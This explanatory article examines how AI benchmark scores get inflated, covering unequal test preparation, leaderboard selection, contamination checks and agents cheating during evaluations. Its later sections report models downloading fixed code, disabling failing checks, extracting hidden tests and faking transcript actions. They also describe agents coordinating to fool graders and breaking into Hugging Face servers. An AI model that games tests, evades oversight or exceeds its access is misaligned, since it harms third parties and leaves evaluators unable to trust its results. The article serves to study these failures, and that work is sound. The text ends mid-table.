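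Without access to the training data, nobody could check directly whether practice explained this lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore gave all 56 models the same practice before testing them. The models trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before taking MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before taking GSM8K. The older models, some of which had scored no better than guessing, improved far more than the newer ones, whose lead almost disappeared. Models trained with more compute still scored higher, so the practice had not erased all differences between models.

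Two further experiments support the explanation. In one, the researchers gave copies of the older models practice and tested them against the originals. The copies gained a lead similar to the one newer models had, and it disappeared once both groups had practised.

The other experiment changed only the format of the questions. The usual procedure for two other benchmarks, ARC (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) and HellaSwag, is to check which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no clear lead under this procedure, but they did when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with the options listed. Their lead on MMLU also disappeared when the researchers removed the list of options. Memorised answers would not produce this pattern, so much of the apparent gain in knowledge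 was probably skill at multiple choice.

Giving every model the same practice changed the rankings as well as the scores. On GSM8K, models moved by 7.7 places on average, and one moved by 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places. Before the equal practice, the Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models seemed to do no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families performed about equally well for their compute.

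### Whose ranking is it?

Whether to use the corrected ranking depends on what someone wants to know. A person who needs school mathematics done with a model as it comes is better served by one already trained on similar problems. A company that plans to train a model further for its own work should care more about how well the model performs after that training. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, accept this and recommend using the correction alongside ordinary testing.

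*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The ordinary rankings often contradicted one another, even on benchmarks for similar skills, but they agreed much better after every model had equal practice. According to an online summary of the paper, the average Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If ties are ignored, this means that two benchmarks ordered a pair of models the same way 76% of the time on average before the practice and 88% after it.

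The correction needs suitable practice material, which may be expensive or private, and the choice of material can change the scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its score on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Variation that large could easily reorder models by itself.

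Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model practises first on a single question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions without their answers. In the second stage, it earns a reward when its answer matches the one it gives most often. Practising on the test questions seems to give little unfair advantage, because in Wang and Heckel's tests, models that practised on half of the questions did almost equally well on the other half.

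They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to several versions that other researchers had trained further to reason better. These versions had led the original by an average of 27 points in published results. After equal practice the lead almost vanished, though versions that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are actually gains in familiarity with the task. The experiment doesn't exclude the possibility that the practice taught the original model to reason, instead of revealing what it could already do, but this seems less likely because the model had only one known answer to learn from.

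### Why benchmarks worked anyway

Moritz Hardt, who co-authored the Kaggle study, ImageNot and the work on equal practice, discusses this history in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Under statistical theory, researchers should have kept test data locked away. Instead, they put it on the internet and tuned against it for years, so the theory's guarantees no longer applied. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because the field advanced mainly through competition on them. He argues that this worked because rankings carried over from one data set to another even though accuracies did not, and researchers needed only a ranking to decide which idea to build on. He thinks they were mostly lucky, and that language models have removed some of the conditions that made that luck possible.

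The main condition for inflated scores to rank models correctly is that the models were prepared equally for the test. ImageNet came with a training set, and its rankings mostly compared designs trained on the same pictures. A language model's score also reflects training data that only its developer can see, so a worse model can score higher because it was trained more heavily on material like the test.

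Leaderboards now also combine many tasks, which can make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on two of them and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two more models are added. Both lose to B on every task but beat A on the third, dropping A from second place to fourth on that task. A's average is now 2, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this, but then the tasks with the widest spread of scores count most.

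Rankings can also fail near the top of an old benchmark, even when all the models are equally prepared for it. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled ImageNet's test images and compared models' accuracy on the old and new labels. The two accuracies rose together closely among the weaker half of the models but less closely among the stronger half, where several models matched the new labels better than the old labels did. Once models are that accurate, they can gain points on the old test by learning the labellers' mistakes.

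There is much less evidence about the models that people choose between in 2026. GSM1k's results are from 2024, when the best models already scored above 95% on GSM8K and the test could hardly separate them. Correcting for practice means training every model in the comparison, which outsiders can rarely do with the leading commercial models. The experiments have therefore relied on models with freely available weights. If two commercial models are a few points apart on a public benchmark, a buyer usually can't tell whether the higher-scoring one is better or was just trained more for that benchmark.

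## How do developers raise scores without building a better model?

Training on test-like material changes the model, but developers can also raise scores with the models they already have by choosing which version to submit or how to run the test. Advance access to the questions gives them more ways to do this. Critics have accused several large AI companies of these practices. Some of the accusations are supported by solid evidence, but others rest on a gap between two numbers that could have innocent explanations.

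### Many private versions, one public score

Chatbot Arena is a website, launched in 2023, where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes feed a rating system similar to the one in chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected share of the votes between them is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning just over 51%.

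In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a sample of live contests from January to March 2025 to identify unreleased models competing under aliases. They found 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate image leaderboard, for a total of 43. A developer could compare all its versions' scores, release the best version, and leave the other scores unpublished.

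LMArena, which runs the Arena, doesn't deny any of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it says that every provider may test as many versions as the site has room for, that its rules on unreleased models have been public since March 2024, and that large laboratories submit more models because they develop more. It also promises to state explicitly in a future policy that all providers may test several versions, which suggests that the old policy didn't make this clear.

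Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how much a developer gains by testing many versions privately. Singh and colleagues simulated this and report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one part of their paper, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objects that the larger figure depends on how much the simulated versions differ from one another, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes.

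Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one of their models without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replies that each score has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the two results are consistent. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can publish the higher of two scores for the same model benefits from this error. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, the best-of-many calculation gives a bonus of about 16 points for the highest-scoring of 10 identical copies and about 21 points for the highest-scoring of 27. Both are much closer to LMArena's figure than to 100.

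A bonus from luck also fades after release, because new votes on the released model don't share the bias. Once the site has collected as many votes after the release as before it, about half of the bonus is gone. But the early score is the one that appears around the launch. Under the old rules, the Arena could announce a model's rank after 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. It now plans to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have arrived, but only when a provider has tested more than 10 versions at once.

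However, developers rarely test identical copies. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, they scored 1097 and 1059. A gap of that size is less likely to be due to chance, and if the first version really does please voters more, its lead will last. Testing several versions can therefore show a developer which one Arena voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps the developer find its best model. But Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length, so a developer choosing among 27 versions may partly be choosing a style.

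Testing private versions also gives developers data, because a developer that runs its own model sees every prompt people send it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with freely available weights shared about 30%. They also trained a small model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena responds that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts, but it doesn't measure how many rating points any company gained that way.

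Some of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the Arena, and they say the study grew out of their frustration with the Arena. This is a reason to be careful with their interpretation, but LMArena accepts the central fact that developers tested many versions and published the score of one.

### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised a very high Arena rank. Users soon discovered that the ranked model was not the one Meta had released. Meta had partly disclosed the difference by describing the leaderboard version as experimental and tuned for conversation. The Arena's operators published what Willison calls a "pseudo-apology". When rumours spread that Meta had also trained Llama 4 on test questions, the head of its generative AI work publicly denied it.

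Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying in an interview published in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said that Meta's team had improved its scores by using different models for different tests, which Branford and Kraft call admitted manipulation. LeCun's remark is strong evidence that Meta picked a model for each test, but it doesn't support the more serious charge of training on the answers. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, mention a version of that charge, in which Meta added reworded test questions to the training data, but they too present it as an allegation.

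Reporting each benchmark score from a different version of a model is misleading even if every score is accurate. Suppose one version scores 80 on conversation and 60 on mathematics, and another scores 65 and 75. A table that reports the best score on each benchmark would show 80 and 75, although neither version achieves both.

### Choosing the test conditions

A developer that submits a single model still has to choose its harness, the software that runs it. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness could move the scores of GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking by more than 10 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that people selected from SWE-bench and checked. Weaker models seem to depend more on the harness.

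Epoch AI sees two legitimate ways to choose a harness. Testers can give every model the same simple harness to compare the models, or use the best product available for each model, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to find the most that current systems can do. It is misleading to compare one model's score from the second kind of test with a rival's score from the first. This can happen without dishonesty, since a developer naturally spends more time getting its own model to work than a competitor's.

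Smaller choices can also affect scores. Outside programs reach a model through an interface called an API, and many developers offer more than one. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer API, and MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark. OpenAI also ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because of technical difficulties. If a model solved 70% of those 477 and would have failed the rest, its score on the full set would be 67%.

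A gap between two scores is weak evidence of cheating, because ordinary choices have such large effects. Reiter (2025), a blogger and researcher on language generation, reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 and got a much lower score than the company had published. Reiter concludes that OpenAI gamed the benchmark, though he grants that its changes to the test might be justified. He is right that the published score was useless for comparing o1 with other systems. But a different harness could explain much of the gap, and developers commonly choose a harness that suits their own model.

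Developers have less room to raise scores through such choices on a multiple-choice test. When Epoch AI ran the science test GPQA-Diamond, changing the prompts and settings moved scores about as much as repeating the test unchanged. A developer could still run the test several times and publish the best result, which would add a few points by luck alone.

Leading developers don't seem to inflate their published scores on any large scale. Epoch AI took the best available model from each of eight developers and compared its published GPQA-Diamond score with the score from Epoch's own runs. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the published scores were on average 0.7 points higher. GPT-5 had a published score of 85.7% and scored 84.5% in Epoch's runs. Even Llama 4 Maverick, from the model family at the centre of the Arena dispute, scored only 2.8 points below its published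 figure. The comparison would have missed modest inflation, because a single model's published score had to be about 4 to 6 points too high for the difference to be statistically significant. It also can't detect leaked questions, which would raise both scores.

### A benchmark that one developer owned

Epoch AI, which also runs other people's benchmarks, announced its own in November 2024. FrontierMath is a collection of new and unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Existing models solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25%. The same day, a revised version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which Epoch had not previously made public.

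In January 2025, a post on the LessWrong forum, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark without knowing who was paying. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided even emailing about the problems, to keep the problems from leaking to AI companies. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and said it had verbally agreed not to train on them.

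According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It would receive the questions but not the solutions for 50 of them, so that Epoch could test models on problems whose solutions no developer had seen. Epoch was still preparing this held-out set, as its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said at the time, but Besiroglu's apology gave the impression that it already existed. Glazer believed that OpenAI's score was genuine but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet.

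An OpenAI researcher gave a more specific defence, saying that the company had downloaded FrontierMath long after it had finalised o3's training data, and had looked at the results only after choosing the final version. If so, the problems could not have influenced o3, but outsiders cannot check his account. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) quotes the critic Gary Marcus, who demanded that OpenAI explain what advantage it had received and whether it had trained on the material even indirectly. Several commenters on the LessWrong post thought training was the wrong thing to worry about. A laboratory that owns hard problems with solutions can test every experimental model on them and keep the changes that help, which its rivals can't do, and the promise not to train on the problems did not rule this out.

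In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of o3 and got about 10%, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported. The two tests were not the same, so the lower score does not by itself confirm the critics' suspicions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for such gaps. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, let the model compute for longer, or used an earlier set of 180 problems where Epoch used 290.

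A better check is to compare OpenAI's models on the problems it can see and the held-out ones. If access had helped, they should do better on the problems OpenAI can see. Epoch has published this comparison for two later models, on the main set (Tiers 1–3) and on Tier 4, a smaller set of even harder problems. The figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

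| Model and problems | Solved, OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems that OpenAI had *not* seen, the opposite of the suspected pattern. On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points worse on the held-out problems, but with only 53 of them, chance could easily produce a gap that size or hide a real advantage of several points. The problems were also less reliable than anyone knew at the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of them.

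OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, owned most of it and had access to it that no competitor had. Contributors and the public didn't know this. No public evidence shows that the access raised a score.

### Looking for leaked questions

The FrontierMath argument would have been easier to settle with a reliable test for contamination. Researchers have several methods that can each detect some cases, but none can show that a model is uncontaminated.

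The most direct method is to search the training data for the test questions. A program cuts each question into short runs of words and looks for the same runs in the training text. This finds exact copies but misses translations and rewordings, such as a question about Anna's 12 apples that has become one about Omar's 12 pens. It can also raise false alarms when a question quotes a well-known passage that appears all over the internet without the answer. Wohnig and colleagues cite audits that found an overlap of more than 45% on question-answering benchmarks, but some of that overlap may not have helped a model. The biggest obstacle is that most leading developers keep their training data secret.

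Outsiders can instead test the model's memory by hiding part of a test question, such as one of the answer options, and asking the model to supply it. Wrong options are fairly arbitrary, so a model that reproduces one word for word has probably seen it before. Wohnig and colleagues report that GPT-4 filled in 57% of hidden answers from MMLU, a test of college-level knowledge, far more than expected by chance. OpenAI has used a related probe on SWE-bench Verified. However, some hidden text is easy to guess. If three options are 10, 20 and 30, the fourth may well be 40. A model that fails the probe may also still have seen the question, because a model can benefit from a question without being able to recite it, and a developer can train a model not to repeat text from its training data.

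The remaining approach is to compare scores on old and fresh questions, as GSM1k did for grade-school arithmetic. It needs no access to the training data and, unlike the other two methods, measures how many points the leak added. But it only works if the fresh questions are equally hard, and writing them is expensive. A small set, such as FrontierMath's held-out problems, misses small effects. The comparison also can't reveal training on the test task, because that raises both scores.

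Writing questions after a model's training ends keeps them out of its training data, but this also offers less protection against leaked answers than it used to, because many models now search the web while they answer. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* describes a study in which some models' scores on question-answering benchmarks fell by 15% when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosted some of the test data. The models had been able to find the answers during the test, which an audit of their training data would not have revealed.

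### What a higher score is worth

Many people who never run a benchmark rely on the results. Branford and Kraft list engineers choosing what to develop next, buyers choosing a model, regulators deciding whether a system is ready for use, and journalists reporting on progress. The developer at the top of a leaderboard gets attention, downloads, citations and trust. Willison thinks billions of dollars of investment depended on the Arena's ratings by 2025.

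None of these writers estimates how much money an extra point is worth to a developer, and it would be hard to separate that from the value of the better model that usually comes with a good score. Developers' spending gives a rough idea. Wohnig and colleagues mention reports that companies have paid hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing costs for a top score on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Benchmarks are also expensive to make. A commenter on LessWrong estimated that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, and the organisations most willing to pay such sums are often the ones whose models the benchmark will test.

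Developers appear to lose much less from being caught than they gain from a good score. Reiter thinks a company's valuation goes up when it reports a good score and doesn't come down when academics question it. He offers no figures, but the timing of the o3 dispute fits his view. OpenAI announced a score of 25% in December 2024, and Epoch published its own result of 10% four months later. When TechRepublic reported the discrepancy, it noted that newer OpenAI models had already overtaken o3.

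## How do AI agents cheat on the tests they take?

An AI agent can also raise its own score during a test by looking up the answer or interfering with the grader. This may mislead the developer itself, which relies on the same tests to find out what its model can do.

### Training rewards whatever passes

Developers often train agents with reinforcement learning. In programming, the reward usually comes from a grader that runs tests. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have described models that found ways during training to pass tests without doing the task.

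Suppose a model tries an honest repair in 80 of 100 attempts and takes a shortcut in the other 20. Honest repairs pass a quarter of the time and shortcuts always pass, so each produces 20 passes. Shortcuts are then a fifth of all attempts but half of the rewarded ones. If training makes the model repeat what earned a reward, the next 100 attempts will include more shortcuts, and the increase will be larger when the honest work is harder.

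An agent can run programs, read files and often search the internet, so it has many more ways to cheat than a model that can only write an answer. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes two broad kinds of cheating that CAISI found in its own records: getting hold of the solution and exploiting the grader. OpenAI's o3 was supposed to repair a piece of software but downloaded a newer version in which the fault was already fixed. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, disabled a failing check instead of fixing the cause. GPT-4o was supposed to bring down a server by exploiting a particular security flaw. It overloaded the server with data instead, and passed because the grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding.

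The UK's AI Security Institute defines cheating as a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* applies the term to what a model does, whatever the reason for that behaviour.

### A program that solves nothing and scores 100%

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much cheating popular benchmarks would allow. Its tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark runs and grades attempts, and to check the design for eight known types of flaw. It then writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks. The program must follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

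The team, at the University of California, Berkeley, had already published an audit of eight agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's exploit program scored 100% on five of them, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (a test for general assistants), and 73% on OSWorld (a test of using a desktop computer). The later paper covers ten benchmarks, and the exploits got near-perfect scores on nine, including SWE-bench Verified. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary too much for one exploit to work on nearly all of them.

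BenchJack found 219 flaws. Many affected only one task and hardly changed the score, but a flaw in a benchmark's basic design could expose every task to cheating. Two design flaws allowed most of the successful exploits. Some benchmarks let the agent work in the same environment as the grader, so the agent's changes could affect the grading. Others accepted test results that the agent's own code could have altered.

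Wang and colleagues had a second agent patch the flaws, and almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But BenchJack then found new ones, and the patches cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half on only four of the benchmarks. Those four were already better designed, with features such as a stronger separation between agent and grader.

The audit shows that cheating is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. BenchJack studied each benchmark in advance and had instructions to avoid doing the tasks. A model being tested is normally told to do the tasks, and may never look for a flaw in the grader.

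### Counting cheats in 1,518 runs

To find out how often models cheat without being asked to, researchers have to read transcripts, the records of everything an agent wrote and did. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode did this for 22 models from seven developers. They used 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a benchmark made from old hacking competitions. In each task, the agent has to find a hidden string of text, the "flag", by breaking into a system or cracking a code. Competitors have often posted their solutions online.

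Every model attempted every task under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The first set did not mention cheating. The second told the model to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the files that run the test. The third listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. A language model checked each transcript for cheating, a simpler program searched for signs it had missed, and people resolved the remaining disagreements.

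| Instructions | Runs with a cheating attempt | Passes | Passes that involved cheating | Clean passes, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cheating | 33.0% | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| Told to solve it legitimately | 18.6% | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
| Warned of automatic failure | 8.5% | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

The middle row covers 21 models, because one model stopped almost immediately in most of its runs.

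When Kouremetis and colleagues gave the agents a search tool and no instructions about cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, nearly always by searching the web for a published solution. A person might well have done the same, but the score is still misleading to someone who wants to use the model on a newly built system, which will have no published solution.

Cheating also hid differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 of the 23 tasks when the instructions didn't mention cheating, but Opus 4.8 passed only 8 without cheating, while GPT-5.5 passed 15.

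Opus 4.8 could solve more than 8 of the tasks. When the researchers told it to solve them legitimately, it passed 20, all cleanly. GPT-5.4 passed 10 tasks without the instruction, 2 of them cleanly, and 11 with it, 9 of them cleanly. Without the instruction, these models had looked up answers to many problems they could probably have solved themselves.

Kouremetis and colleagues seem to overstate how much cheating raised the scores. They attribute to cheating the whole 15-point difference between the overall pass rate of 41.5% and the clean pass rate of 26.1%. But models told not to cheat passed about 35% of runs cleanly. Compared with that rate, the overall pass rate is inflated by roughly 6 or 7 points. This estimate is uncertain because each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, and chance alone could change a model's result by about four tasks. Some of the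 clean passes may also depend on solutions the models saw in training, which would not show up in a transcript.

Instructions reduced cheating, but eight models still passed at least one task by cheating under the strictest instructions. Web searches for solutions fell from 161 runs to 25. Runs in which the agent searched the test's own files and settings rose from 15 to 20, and seven models did this only after the strict warning. In seven cases, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. An earlier study, *ImpossibleBench*, found a larger effect. It altered programming tasks so that only a shortcut could pass, and according to Kouremetis and colleagues, stricter instructions cut cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%.

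### Why earlier audits found so little

Hamin and Edelman reported in late 2025 that CAISI had found successful cheating in 0.3% of Cybench runs and in even smaller shares of SWE-bench Verified runs. The highest rate was 4.8%, on a test of exploiting known security flaws. Another audit in April 2026 found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%.

Some of the gap comes from what each audit counted. CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs, including failures, while Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passes. As a share of all runs, Dreadnode's figure is 15.4% (78 of 506). The audits also defined cheating differently. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a search as cheating if it named the competition or the challenge, while the April audit counted only confirmed downloads of a solution.

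But 15.4% is about 50 times CAISI's figure, so the tests must have mattered too. CAISI reviewed old records, many from models such as GPT-4o that were much weaker than those of 2026. Only o3 and GPT-5 had found Cybench answers online, and they had reached the web through their programming tools, while Dreadnode's agents had a search tool.

CAISI's low figures also exclude failed attempts, which were much more common. All 14 models in one of its comparisons tried at least once to guess a flag without solving the task, and every guess was wrong. Weak models may therefore have low cheating rates in CAISI's results partly because they were bad at cheating.

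AISI, like Dreadnode, counted attempts to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI tested, each from OpenAI or Anthropic, tried to cheat, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In Dreadnode's runs, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 56.5% of tasks without a rule against it, 30.4% with the plain instruction and 8.7% with the strict one. AISI's tasks came with rules, so a figure between the last two is not surprising, though the tasks were different.

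How often a model cheats can depend heavily on the test. Kouremetis and colleagues cite 2025 results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks but in over 30% on a set of AI research tasks. Buntz reports that the rate reached 100% on some of the research tasks where the model could see how its work would be scored. A model therefore has no single rate of cheating, and a low rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

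Neither AISI nor Dreadnode found a consistent link between how capable models are and how often they cheat. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a lot. Its results suggest that asking the model afterwards is a poor way to detect cheating. The models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, which takes time and can still miss things.

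### One model, three scores

An evaluator that finds cheating must still decide how to score the runs where a model cheated. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half of the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says METR used more than 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

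GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
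|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured ability. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 50% if the evaluator excludes them, and 70% if they count as successes. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, so these tasks are longer than its horizon under the first method, equal to it under the second, and shorter than it under the third.

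Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task without cheating, which Dreadnode's results show is often wrong. Counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Leaving the cheats out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

The choice also changes how the model compares with competing models. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both, but that figure is well beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably.

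METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and the general trend in AI progress. That is a reasonable judgement, but it means the independent test relied partly on the developer's own results. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

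Running the tasks again with stricter instructions might have helped. METR says the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. In Dreadnode's study, a plain instruction turned most of the cheated passes into clean ones for some models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents taking a test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known security flaw, which the agent has to exploit to capture a flag. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that a research model for internal use was mainly responsible.

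The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. ExploitGym's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw in the software could not be exploited. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

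Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. They held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the grader to check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to fool this check. They tried to replace the target software with an easier version, to alter their own transcripts and to tamper with the grading.

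The attack on Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, grew out of this work. About 700 agents took part, looking for records of other ExploitGym runs there that would show how the grader worked. METR concludes that they seemed to be trying to understand the grader more than to find the answers, since many were already confident that their own tasks had no solution. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack as it happened.

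OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to fool. As far as METR could tell, the flags the agents had worked out in the first few hours would have passed.

METR's account covers only the days up to 13 July, OpenAI could remove non-public information from it, and the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They also found that about 7% of those transcripts contained faked actions. The fakes they noticed were small trials, but they could not rule out more elaborate ones they had missed. The possibility of undetected fakes is a problem for every study that detects cheating by reading transcripts, including Dreadnode's.

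The impossible tasks may matter beyond this one case, because a task that can't be solved leaves a persistent agent no way to pass except cheating. Evaluators usually worry about a different effect of broken tasks, which is that they make a good model look worse than it is. AISI once set up a security test incorrectly, so that nobody could solve it, and the model kept trying to cheat until it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off AISI's security alarms but did no damage.

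## Why can a flawed realistic benchmark be more useful than a clean toy one?

A benchmark built from real work can go wrong in more ways than a toy one. The agent needs tools and often the internet, users leave things out of their instructions, and the grader may consist of tests written for another purpose. A small puzzle with one correct answer avoids most of these problems. The realistic benchmark can still be more useful, because a puzzle score, however exact, may have little to do with what people want from the model.

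### Noise costs less than measuring the wrong thing

Suppose a buyer wants to know which models will be most useful for office work and can choose between a toy test and a realistic test with some faulty tasks. How well each test predicts usefulness depends on two numbers. The true correlation is how closely the ability behind the score tracks usefulness, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from random error. It was 80% in the earlier example, where ability had a standard deviation of 10 and error a standard deviation of 5. If the buyer can measure usefulness itself without error, then

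observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Noise does less damage than one might expect, because a test's correlation with whatever it is meant to predict can be as high as the square root of its reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which applies the methods of psychological testing to language models, gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.40. Error accounts for 60% of the variation in its scores, but the correlation can still reach 0.63.

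The table compares the buyer's two tests, using invented numbers. The last row assumes that scores and usefulness both follow bell curves.

| | Toy test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| True correlation with usefulness | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reliability | 0.98 | 0.70 |
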